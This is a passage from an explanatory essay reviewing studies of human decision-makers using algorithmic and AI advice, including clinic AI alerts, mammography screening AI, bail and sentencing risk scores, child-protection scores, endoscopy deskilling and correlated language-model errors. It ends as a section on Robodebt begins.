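The expert panel rated diagnoses, treatment plans and notes more highly when clinicians had the tool. But there was no clear difference in how many patients with a fever received antibiotics (76% with the tool and 79% without it), and neither the diagnosis nor the treatment of high blood pressure improved. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost.

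Some clinicians in the group without the tool had probably just spent weeks using AI Consult, because the trial began four days after the earlier rollout ended, at largely the same clinics and with a new random assignment. If they had learned from it, the difference between the groups would shrink. Wang and Baiocchi use the term "skilling effect" for the effect, good or bad, that remains after someone loses access to a tool. They also point out that a useful tool may show no overall effect in a trial if its advice is delivered badly.

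### Good advice that clinicians ignored

The panel also reviewed 1,000 of the model's outputs that came with a red alert. It rated 91.8% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged their responses unjustified in 71.6%.

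Since clinicians followed only 195 of the 1,000 outputs in full, at least 521 of the 716 unjustified responses must have involved rejecting some of the advice. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people generally over-trusted machines. The warnings were usually sound and clinicians had to click to dismiss them, but most clinicians still did less than the warnings recommended.

The clinicians may still have had automation bias despite this result. The panel reviewed red alerts, so it could measure how people respond when the machine flags a decision, but not whether they become less careful when it shows a green tick. Acting on a red alert also means changing a decision already made, perhaps in front of the patient, which is harder than accepting advice before deciding. The same people may well ignore red alerts and rely on green ticks.

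The panel may also have been too hard on the clinicians. A suggestion can be safe and appropriate but not worth acting on, such as one to ask another question about a cold. Njeri told Michigan Public that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time and that the rest are seldom wrong. An officer who may see five or six patients an hour has some reason to act on only some of the suggestions. But some of the alerts that clinicians did not act on were serious. During the earlier rollout, an infant with low oxygen died after AI Consult raised several red alerts recommending oxygen and a new examination. The clinician may never have seen them, because the pop-ups were not yet reliable.

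Both studies used GPT-4o, which Penda chose partly for its speed. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which would probably raise fewer pointless alerts and miss fewer errors. But if clinicians follow only part of most good advice, a better model will have a limited effect until they have more reason or time to act on the advice.

### A second look at mammograms

In Germany two radiologists independently read every screening mammogram. Between 2021 and 2023 the PRAIM study followed 463,094 women at 12 screening sites, where radiologists could choose to read with software from Vara. Nora Eisemann and colleagues published the results in 2025, and some of the researchers worked for Vara.

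The software has a feature called the safety net, which checks scans that a radiologist has already marked as normal. If the software rates such a scan as highly suspicious, it shows an alert with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist can change the reading or keep it.

Among 260,739 examinations with the software, the safety net produced 3,959 alerts, or about one in 66. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts (27%). After further review, 541 women came back for more tests, and 204 of them had breast cancer. That is one cancer for every 19 alerts. The other 337 women had extra tests that found no cancer.

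Radiologists rejected nearly three-quarters of the alerts, but the check was still useful because a missed cancer can be fatal and rejecting an alert takes little effort. The second radiologist might have found some of the 204 cancers without the alerts.

Overall, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% after adjustment, and did not call back more women for tests. The increase can't all be attributed to the safety net, because the software also labelled more than half of the scans as normal beforehand, which may have let radiologists give more attention to the others. The study was also not randomised. Radiologists decided when to use the software, and the researchers could adjust only for the differences between the groups that they had recorded.

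The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening or screening with AI. The software scored each scan before any radiologist read it. One radiologist then read the scans with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with the highest scores, with suspicious areas marked for them. The software therefore determined how many radiologists read each scan and gave them advice, but it did not check decisions they had already made.

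Kristina Lång's team published the latest results in *The Lancet* in January 2026:

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

An interval cancer is one that a doctor diagnoses after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. The rate of interval cancers is a better measure of screening than the number of cancers found, because some tumours that screening detects would never have caused harm. The AI group's rate was 12% lower, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. Screening with AI was therefore no worse by the standard the trial's designers had set, and it reduced the number of readings by 44%.

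Screening with AI found 76 more cancers but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening or never caused symptoms. Finding a dangerous tumour two years earlier may be very valuable, but the trial has not yet followed the women long enough to show whether fewer of them die.

### Loan officers who decide twice

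*The Power of Disagreement* (Lu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment in which people and an algorithm evaluated loan applications together. According to *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, Tian Lu's summary of his research, each evaluator first made an independent decision, then saw the algorithm's recommendation and made a final one. The researchers varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant, and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons.

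The final decisions were better than those of either the evaluators or the algorithm alone. This is unusual, judging by the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu explains that the algorithm was already very accurate and that the gain came from a small number of corrections. The results got worse when evaluators disagreed with it too often. The corrections mainly led to loans for applicants whom the algorithm would have wrongly refused, without significantly increasing the number of approved borrowers who defaulted.

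Evaluators made the most useful corrections when the algorithm seemed to contradict itself. For example, it might recommend refusing a loan but list a long record of punctual repayment among its main reasons. An evaluator can see that this is odd without knowing more about credit than the algorithm does. When the evaluator and the algorithm only weighed factors differently, they disagreed often, but the disagreement produced no gain.

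Showing the algorithm's reasons helped evaluators who had rich information and harmed those who had little. In a related experiment described in Lu's summary, human evaluators reduced defaults only when they had both extensive information and the machine's explanations.

Loans are a good setting for such a test because a lender eventually learns whether a borrower repaid. But nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid, which is known as the selective labels problem, and the result for wrongful refusals depends on how well the experiment dealt with it.

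### Alert fatigue

Hospitals have used automatic drug-safety alerts for decades. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of them. A typical alert warns that two medicines may interact, often when the doctor already knows this and has prescribed the combination deliberately.

A high override rate doesn't prove that people are being careless. In 2014 Karen Nanji and colleagues studied about 157,000 medication alerts for outpatients and found that prescribers had overridden just over half of them. Reviewers judged that 53% of a sample of those overrides were appropriate. The other 47% are a concern because prescribers who get used to dismissing useless warnings can also dismiss a useful one.

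Repetition seems to be a major reason clinicians ignore alerts. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians and found that the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit. It also fell as more of the reminders repeated earlier ones for the same patient. Acceptance was not clearly lower among clinicians with heavier workloads, which suggests that people ignore alerts more because they have learned that the alerts contain nothing new than because they are tired.

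The obvious remedy is to interrupt people only for the worst dangers. In 2009, Marilyn Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals that used the same information about drug interactions. One sorted its alerts into three levels of severity and the other displayed them all alike. Doctors accepted 29% of the alerts that interrupted them at the first hospital and 10% at the second. For the most severe interactions, they accepted 100% and 34%, but the first hospital's software did not let them override those alerts, so the 100% does not measure their judgement.

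Penda's three colours follow the same logic, and its staff spent weeks adjusting them. Early versions raised red alerts when notes lacked details of a patient's history that Penda's staff did not routinely record, or a child's blood pressure, which they do not usually measure. In testing, closing one red alert could trigger another check of the unfinished notes, which produced another red alert. After these repairs, more than a third of visits still triggered a red alert at some point, compared with one in 66 for the German safety net. Some of Penda's clinicians complained of alert fatigue.

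Sepsis warnings show that people will respond to frequent alerts under some conditions. In 2022, Katharine Henry and colleagues reported on TREWS, a sepsis warning system used at five American hospitals. Doctors and other senior clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. Sepsis can kill within hours, so alerts that are confirmed this often give clinicians good reason to check them.

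Forcing people to comply is riskier. Brian Strom and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to ordinary practice or to an alert that almost completely blocked them from prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that can make it dangerous. Clinicians gave up the combination after 57% of alerts, compared with 14% in the other group. But the alert delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs, and the researchers stopped the trial early. When clinicians cannot override a check, it in effect makes the decision, and its false alarms can keep patients from getting the treatment they need.

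### Why some checks changed outcomes and others did not

The trials differ in who saw the machine's output, when they saw it and how often it interrupted them:

| | Who saw it, and when | How often | Effect on decisions | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Consult, 2026 trial | Clinical officer, while writing notes | Red flag in over a third of visits during the earlier rollout | Better-rated diagnoses and treatment plans | No clear change in treatment failure |
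| PRAIM safety net | Radiologist, after marking a scan normal | 1.5% of scans | 204 cancers found after accepted alerts | Later illness and deaths unknown |
| MASAI | Radiologist, before and during reading | Score for every scan | 29% more cancers found, with 44% fewer readings | Interval cancers no worse |
| Loan experiment | Evaluator, after a first decision | Every application | Better than person or algorithm alone | Fewer wrongful refusals |
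| Warfarin block | Prescriber, on ordering the drugs | Every order for that pair | Far fewer dangerous combinations | Four delayed treatments |

The differences more likely come from how directly each decision affects the patient's outcome than from timing. Timing alone can't explain them, because AI Consult and the safety net both checked decisions only after people had made them. When a radiologist accepts a correct alert, the woman has a biopsy and a surgeon can remove the tumour. But a clinical officer who accepts one may write a fuller note, prescribe a cheaper antibiotic or order a test that the patient never takes, and most of the patients were going to recover anyway.

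The safety net also has a narrower task than AI Consult. It checks only whether a scan looks like cancer, and its developers could train it on scans with known results. AI Consult comments on any illness at any stage of a visit, so it has many more opportunities to make correct but unimportant comments. Penda might get more benefit per interruption if it reserved red alerts for the few situations where a mistake can kill within days, such as an infant with low oxygen, but it would lose many of the small improvements that the rating doctors rewarded.

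All these systems showed their output to the person making the decision, but an organisation could show it to someone else. Lu's research summary describes an unpublished field experiment on purchasing at a Chinese environmental technology firm. When only managers saw the AI's recommendations, the buyers worked harder, apparently because they knew someone could compare their work with the machine's. When the buyers saw the recommendations, they put in less effort and costs rose. Similarly, Penda's tool had little measurable effect on treatment errors until Penda told clinicians how their unresolved red flags compared with their colleagues'. In a court or a benefits office, though, this kind of monitoring could teach people to agree with the machine rather than to think harder.

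None of these trials compared the machine's advice with empty or random prompts, though Penda could do so fairly easily. Its software can already record flags without displaying them, so Penda could instead show some clinicians a plain request to reread their notes, at random moments but as often as their colleagues see a red alert. If these requests prevented nearly as many errors as the alerts, a clinic could get most of the benefit without a language model.

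## What happened when courts, agencies and clinics adopted machine advice

At one hearing in Dane County, the prosecution asked for $300 in cash bail and the public defender asked for a signature bond. PBS Wisconsin reported that the court official thought it was "a close call" and decided to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment", which meant a signature bond. The official saw the score before deciding, so it served as advice rather than a check. If advice mainly affects close cases like this one, it will change few decisions, and those changes may have little effect on what happens afterwards.

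### Dane County's results

The printout did influence decisions. In the interim data from the trial, the judge departed from the formula's recommendation in 30.1% of cases without the printout and 24.5% with it. The counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues give show where the change came from:

| Formula's recommendation | Cash bail without the printout | Cash bail with the printout |
|---|---|---|
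| Cash bail | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) |
| Signature bond | 15% (89 of 599) | 11% (70 of 613) |
| All cases | 25% (238 of 943) | 26% (243 of 948) |

The judge moved towards the recommendation in both directions, so the printout affected who had to pay more than how many did.

To see whether these decisions were better, the researchers had to compare how often the judge demanded cash bail unnecessarily with and without the printout. Random assignment makes this comparison possible despite the selective labels problem. Suppose N people in every 1,000 would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Because printouts were assigned at random, N should be about the same in both groups. If the judge gives signature bonds to 600 of these people with the printout and 590 without it, the number who face unnecessary cash bail is N − 600 with it and N − 590 without it. That is ten fewer people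 with the printout, whatever N is. In the real data the differences were small, and none was statistically significant.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked how much weight someone would have to give unnecessary cash bail, relative to a mistaken signature bond, to prefer the judge alone to the formula alone. For missed court dates, the data clearly support preferring the judge if that weight is at least 1.63. For new violence, the threshold is 0.35. They tried weights from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the data clearly supported preferring the formula. With new crime as the outcome, the best rule they found was to show the judge the printout only for people with fairly high scores and a violence flag. That would reduce the judge's error rate by only one percentage point.

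The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, January 2024), found the same modest movement towards the recommendations. It found no significant change in any measured outcome, including missed hearings, new violence, days in jail and racial disparities. New criminal activity followed in 28% of cases with the printout and 27% without it.

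They tentatively offer two explanations. The score may have separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than those with low scores. Bail may also have had little effect on behaviour. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of arrestees would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail, and that the rest would act the same way under either.

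A rough calculation shows how much the second explanation could account for. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% received signature bonds with the printout and 58% without it. In 1,000 such cases, the printout would lead to cash bail for 130 more people. If cash bail deterred 5% of them, it would prevent misbehaviour by six or seven people, far too few to show up in the trial. A much better score would be limited in the same way. Wisconsin's schools had a similar problem with their dropout warnings.

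An average effect near zero can hide effects on particular groups. In an early analysis of preliminary data, Imai and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the printout made decisions more lenient for women, whatever their risk, and harsher for men with high scores.

The county ended randomization four years before the trial's final report. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), a memo from December 2019, announced that staff would print the score for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. The trial found no harm from the printout, so the decision may not have hurt defendants, but it ended the random comparison that could have shown whether the score's influence changed with longer use.

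### Virginia's judges and young offenders

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk people convicted of nonviolent crimes out of prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac compared sentences before and after the change. People with high scores began to receive longer sentences and people with low scores shorter ones, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

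One reason for the disappointing result is that judges often went easy on young defendants, who have a high risk of reoffending. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they regard young people as less to blame for what they do. Age is also one of the most useful facts for predicting crime, so a judge who refuses to hold youth against a defendant gives up much of the score's predictive value. That judge may still understand the risk well, so it would be a mistake to count every such sentence as a failed prediction.

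Other departures from the score are harder to defend. According to *Man and machine*, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges were more lenient than the score implied towards people who were married or had jobs, and harsher towards Black defendants. Leniency towards young defendants and bias against Black defendants both appear in the records as overrides, and a court could not use better predictions to decide which to allow.

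Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations to divert people from prison. Fewer people would have gone to prison, sentences would have been shorter, and reoffending would have been slightly higher. The legislature might still have considered this a success, because it wanted fewer low-risk people in prison. Like Kleinberg's bail simulation, this one assumes that the people judges locked up were no riskier than similar people they released.

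Risk assessment also lost influence over time outside Virginia. When a large Texas county introduced a risk assessment policy overnight, pretrial detention fell by 8.5% and bonds that required no money rose by 6.5%. Both effects disappeared within two months, so a six-week study would have missed the decline.

The observational evidence is more favourable, but there are several reasons to be cautious about it, including short follow-up. *Man and machine* describes a 2019 review in which Jodi Viljoen and colleagues pooled 22 studies of risk assessment tools. The odds of incarceration were 37% lower with a tool, which would reduce a 50% chance of incarceration to about 39%, and the odds of reoffending were 15% lower. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the reviewers rated the evidence as weak. A court that adopts a risk tool may well be trying to reduce its jail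 population in other ways at the same time. The Dane County trial doesn't have this problem, but it covers only one county and one tool.

### The few bail judges who improve on the algorithm

In a 2023 working paper, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. They used the random assignment of cases to judges to estimate how each judge's overrides affected misconduct before trial, including in cases where the defendant stayed in jail. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of them made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% improved on the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

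To find out why, the researchers collected information from case files that the algorithm did not use, such as aggravating circumstances, homelessness and the pretrial officer's recommendation. This information helped them predict the decisions of the better judges. Both groups of judges departed from the algorithm because of facts it lacked, but only the better judges chose relevant ones. They were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved a violent charge against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct before trial.

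The explanation is tentative, because *Man and machine* gives the number of judges as 62, so the better group would contain about six people. Still, it suggests that a few assessors in prisons and probation may make good overrides, even though overrides there have poor results on average.

Ashesh Rambachan used the New York bail data behind Kleinberg's simulated algorithm to estimate that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Using an algorithm only for the kinds of case where those mistakes occur gave better results than leaving every decision to the judges. Whether replacing the judges in all cases would also help depended on how one weighs the harm of jail against the harm of misconduct.

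A court could in principle let its better judges override the algorithm and restrict the others. But it would take a long time to learn from the judges' records which ones are better. If a judge is right in 55 of 100 overrides, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the true rate could be below half. The record would also leave out every override that put the defendant in jail.

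### Child protection workers and a faulty score

Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016 they have had a score from 1 to 20, calculated from hundreds of items in public records. It estimates the risk that the county will later place the child outside the home or receive another report about them. If the score for placement risk reaches 18, the screen labels an investigation "mandatory", though a worker can still decline if a supervisor approves.

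For some time after the launch, a technical fault fed the model wrong data, often zeros where a family had a record, so some of the scores workers saw were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers had seen and done. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the launch, excluding those that the law required the county to investigate.

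Workers did pay attention to the score. The county continued to investigate about 45% of reports, presumably because it lacked the staff to investigate more, but it chose different ones. It investigated 71% of children whose correct score would have triggered the mandatory label, up from 58%. The share of investigated cases in which the county found no need to offer services fell from 63% to 56%, which suggests that workers were choosing better.

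The workers also seemed to resist many of the wrong scores. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the others. The visiting social workers tended to agree with them, accepting for services more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low and 15% of the other investigated families in that range. Even when the displayed score for placement was more than 12 points too low, workers chose to investigate high-risk children about as often as when the screen showed the mandatory label.

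De-Arteaga and colleagues give several reasons why the workers did so well. The workers heard the call and could look up the original records, which were correct even when the model's data were not. They had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. The screen also didn't explain the score, and an explanation might have discouraged them from checking the records themselves.

The workers may not have noticed any errors, however. Someone who reads a family's file and hears a frightening call will often investigate whatever the score is, which still protects the child but is different from spotting a faulty number. The recalculated scores are also only predictions, and part of the mismatch came from information that changed as a case developed, such as the suspected abuser's identity. If investigations produced some of that information, an investigated family's score could have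 risen afterwards, making it look as if the worker had recognised an underestimate. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes mattered much less than the fault did, which is plausible because the fault affected so many records.

Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the cases that wrongly carried the mandatory label, compared with 66% of all cases with the label. This shows some resistance, but the rate was still above the county's average of 45%. Some of these families probably had fairly high correct scores, so the label may not explain all of the gap between 57% and 45%. For displayed scores below the highest range, overestimates made no clear difference to what workers did.

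The score did not seem to widen racial differences in Allegheny County. The investigation rate fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for White children. In Kentucky's bail courts, the way judges used a risk score widened the racial gap in detention, according to work by Alex Albright that De-Arteaga and colleagues describe. Judges in whiter counties followed the score's recommendations more often, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for White ones.

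The fault shows how people respond to bad advice, but the before-and-after comparison can't show whether the score made children safer. Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills tested this in a field experiment that randomly determined which maltreatment reports came with an algorithm's score. Children whose reports had a score made fewer hospital visits for injuries, and racial differences in families' contact with the service were smaller. Workers' notes suggest that having the score let them concentrate on other details of the report, and the improvements did not come just from investigating the children with the highest scores.

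If that explanation is right, researchers can't measure a tool's value by how often people follow it. The Dane County judge moved towards the score without any improvement for the public, while fewer children were hurt when these workers used their tool in a less obvious way. An investigation can also accomplish more than cash bail, because it can remove a child from danger, whereas cash bail seems to change the behaviour of very few people.

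### Endoscopists without their AI

In Allegheny County, the workers could still rely on skills they had learned before the score was introduced. A Polish study suggests that such skills may fade. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres began using AI that marks possible growths on the screen. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had the AI.

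*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues, compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Examinations | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
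| Before, without AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex. This may be because doctors who get used to a machine pointing out growths search less actively when it is off.

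But the study was observational, and other things could have changed at the same time. The total number of examinations rose 74%, from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been more hurried. The later patients may also have differed in ways the records didn't capture. If they had fewer growths, the rate would have fallen even if the doctors were just as skilled as before.

The bottom row of the table is a reason to take these alternatives seriously. Doctors with AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below their rate of 28.4% without it a few months earlier. Randomised trials have generally found that this kind of AI increases detection. So either the doctors lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or something else reduced detection in both groups. The figures don't show which, though three months seems a short time for a specialist who has done thousands of procedures to lose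 so much skill.

The Polish study has no comparison group of doctors who never had the AI, so it can't measure the skilling effect that Wang and Baiocchi describe. It also can't distinguish a lasting loss of skill from lapses of attention when the AI was off, and those lapses might disappear after a few weeks without it.

### Whether judgement needs practice

An older argument extends this worry from perceptual skills, such as spotting a growth, to moral judgement. Aristotle thought that people acquire practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation calls for, by exercising it. Someone becomes generous by repeatedly working out how much to give, to whom and when, until giving well comes naturally. If algorithms take over decisions about hiring, lending and punishment, people will have fewer chances to develop this ability, even if the algorithms decide more fairly than people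 did. Their judgement could also get worse in decisions that no machine has taken over, such as how to treat a friend.

*Practical Wisdom*, by the psychologist Barry Schwartz and the political scientist Kenneth Sharpe, describes a case often used to show what is at stake when judges lose discretion. Lois Forer, a judge in Pennsylvania, had to sentence a man who had lost his job, panicked about feeding his family and robbed a taxi driver with a toy gun. She gave him 11 months, less than the two-year minimum, and let him leave jail during the day to work. The prosecution appealed, and a higher court insisted on the minimum. Forer imposed it and then resigned. The case involved a fixed sentencing rule rather than a statistical prediction, but the rule left her as little discretion as a binding prediction would have.

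In MIT Sloan Management Review, Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum worry less about lost skill than about a change in what people mean by a right decision. They argue that when calculation replaces judgement, "right" can come to mean the correct output, and that judgement also needs imagination and empathy. Virginia's judges offer some reassurance, because they saw risk scores for years and still treated youth as a reason for mercy.

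The usual reply to the Aristotelian argument is that people have always let some skills go. Few drivers can navigate by the stars, and nobody thinks they are worse people for it. A defendant also has little reason to accept being jailed by a careless judge so that the judge can practise. This reply is strong when the machine makes better decisions. Even then, according to the Aristotelian argument, something else of value may still be lost.

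People can probably let a skill lapse safely if they don't need it to notice when the machine fails. A driver whose navigation system fails will know fairly quickly and can ask for directions. A doctor who has stopped looking carefully for growths won't know what the AI has missed, and neither will the patient. Child protection workers face the same problem. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether workers who joined after the score was introduced, and so never learned to decide without it, would resist wrong scores as well as those who joined earlier did.

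Practice alone doesn't guarantee good judgement. Aristotle observed that playing the lyre produces both good and bad players. A bail judge who decides in a minute and never learns the outcome may be practising haste. Protecting such a judge's opportunities to decide would do little to develop anyone's practical wisdom.

### What makes discretion worth having

These cases suggest that discretion helps most when the person has relevant information that the machine lacks. Call workers heard the caller and could read the correct records, and the better bail judges noticed aggravating circumstances. But extra information doesn't help someone who can't tell which parts of it matter, as the weaker judges showed with out-of-state addresses.

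People are more likely to learn what matters if they find out how their decisions turned out. A hotline worker can learn what a visiting social worker found, at least for the reports the county investigates. A bail judge could get a regular list of the people released against the algorithm's advice, showing who missed court or faced a new charge. The list would be cheap to produce and would give the judge the count of good and bad exceptions that Meehl wanted.

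Reading a file also takes time. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite experiments in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely too much on machines, and they think it helped that Allegheny's workers had time to inspect the records. An agency that buys a score to handle more cases with fewer staff may therefore remove one of the conditions that made the score safe to use.

Finally, officials consider who will be blamed if a decision goes wrong. According to research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues, when clerical errors in Maryland produced wrong sentencing recommendations, judges were more likely to follow those that were too lenient towards violent offenders and tended to discount those that were too harsh. This may be because a lenient recommendation protects judges from criticism for a sentence they already wanted to give.

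Allegheny County's rules, by contrast, encourage investigation. A worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate a family with the mandatory label, but needs no approval to investigate one with a low score. If a child dies after a worker has dismissed the label, the worker and the supervisor will both have to explain their decision, whereas a harmless family investigated because of a wrong score may never find out why.

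## Automated decisions at scale and the inquiries into them

A child protection worker who misreads a file may send an investigator to one harmless family. A program with the same mistake built in repeats it for every family with a similar file. Automation can therefore increase the harm from errors even when the error rate stays the same.

Automated systems process cases quickly, so a fault can affect many more people before anyone notices it. Before 2015, Australia's welfare department reviewed about 20,000 files a year in which a recipient's declared income did not match tax records, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. The automated scheme known as Robodebt was meant to handle as many cases in a week as the department usually handled in a year, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*. A fault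 that went unnoticed for six months would affect about 10,000 reviews at the old rate and 520,000 at the planned one.

Automation can also shift the burden of proof. An official usually has to gather evidence before acting on a suspicion, but an automated system can issue its decision first and leave the person to disprove it. That person may not have old payslips or know what data the system used. People who are ill or have changed address are the least likely to manage this, so many errors may never be discovered.

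### Ten lenders and one model

Suppose that ten lenders each wrongly refuse 5% of sound applicants. If the lenders make their mistakes independently, the chance that a sound applicant who applies to all ten is refused by all of them is 0.05¹⁰, about one in ten trillion. If they all use the same model, the chance is 5%.

| | Ten independent lenders | Ten lenders with one model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals in total | 500,000 | 500,000 |
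| Applicants refused at least once | About 401,000 | 50,000 |
| Applicants refused by all ten | Almost certainly none | 50,000 |

The total number of errors is the same, and they affect fewer people under the shared model. But all ten lenders refuse those people, so they can't get a loan at all, whereas someone refused by only one lender can still borrow from another.

Real lenders are never fully independent, because they use many of the same credit records. Even a little overlap can leave many more people refused by every lender. Suppose that 1% of sound applicants have an oddity in their records that makes every lender refuse them, and that each lender's other mistakes are independent. Each lender still refuses 5% of sound applicants, but all ten now refuse the same 10,000 people.

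Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that arbitrary algorithms are a moral problem because they can exclude people from a whole field of work. One employer who rejects people for a silly reason does them limited harm, since other employers will judge them differently. People lose something much more important when the same reason keeps them out of the entire field.

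### When a better algorithm leads to worse hiring

Algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, can also harm the decision-makers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies two firms that each want to hire one person. Each firm can use its own recruiter's ranking of the candidates or an algorithm's ranking that is the same for both firms. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

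Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions that common models of ranking can satisfy, two firms can each have reason to use an algorithm that leaves both worse off. The algorithm is more accurate than either firm's recruiter, so each firm does better by using it whatever the other does. But both firms would hire better people on average if neither used it.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Two of three candidates are good and one is bad, and nobody can tell the two good ones apart. A recruiter ranks the bad candidate first 20% of the time, second 30% of the time and last 50% of the time. For the algorithm, the figures are 5%, 45% and 50%. A firm's chance of hiring the bad candidate is then:

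| | Other firm uses a recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiter | 24% | 26.6% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 13.5% | 25% |

The algorithm gives a firm a lower risk in both columns, so both firms adopt it and end up with a risk of 25% instead of 24%. The firm that hires second is worse off because it has to take the algorithm's second choice, who is the bad candidate 45% of the time. With separate recruiters, the second firm would have had an independent opinion of the candidates.

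The loss in this example is only one percentage point, and later work suggests that such losses are usually limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in its hiring model and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a shared system could do better than many separate ones if it combined the estimates of many algorithms. In its comparison, the combined system did best, separate systems did almost as well, and a single ordinary algorithm did somewhat worse.

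These results are about hiring, where a firm that wrongly rejects one person usually hires another. Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg have argued that applicants may even benefit on average from a shared algorithm, because those it rates highly can choose among several offers. Applicants it rejects everywhere don't share that benefit. The argument is also less relevant to a benefits office, where wrongly refusing one person doesn't open up a place for another.

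### How often language models make the same mistake

Lenders may not avoid monoculture by buying language models from different companies, because those models can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, pairs drawn from 71 models did so 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

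Kim and colleagues then had 20 language models rank 60 real CVs, and used the rankings to simulate firms that each interview the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. All the firms had the same job description, so some of these people were presumably unsuitable. In a simulation of a whole labour market, with limited places at each firm, the people who were hired got jobs they liked better when all the firms shared a single model, as Peng and Garg had predicted.

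Models also made shared mistakes in more recent tests. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but voting couldn't identify which one. This is a problem for a shared system that combines models, because it works best when its members make different mistakes.

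*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three language models' forecasts on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research typically found 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. This comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the human figures come from different questions, and an event that surprises everyone pushes all forecasters' errors in the same direction. People also share errors in other settings, such as when they choose the same tempting wrong answers in exams. Still, an agency that checks one language model's output with another should expect the second model to miss many of the first one's errors.

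### Robodebt

Robodebt used crude income averaging. It involved no language model or machine learning, and it found no patterns in past cases. It therefore provides little evidence about the accuracy of statistical rules, but a lot about what can happen when an agency automates a decision.

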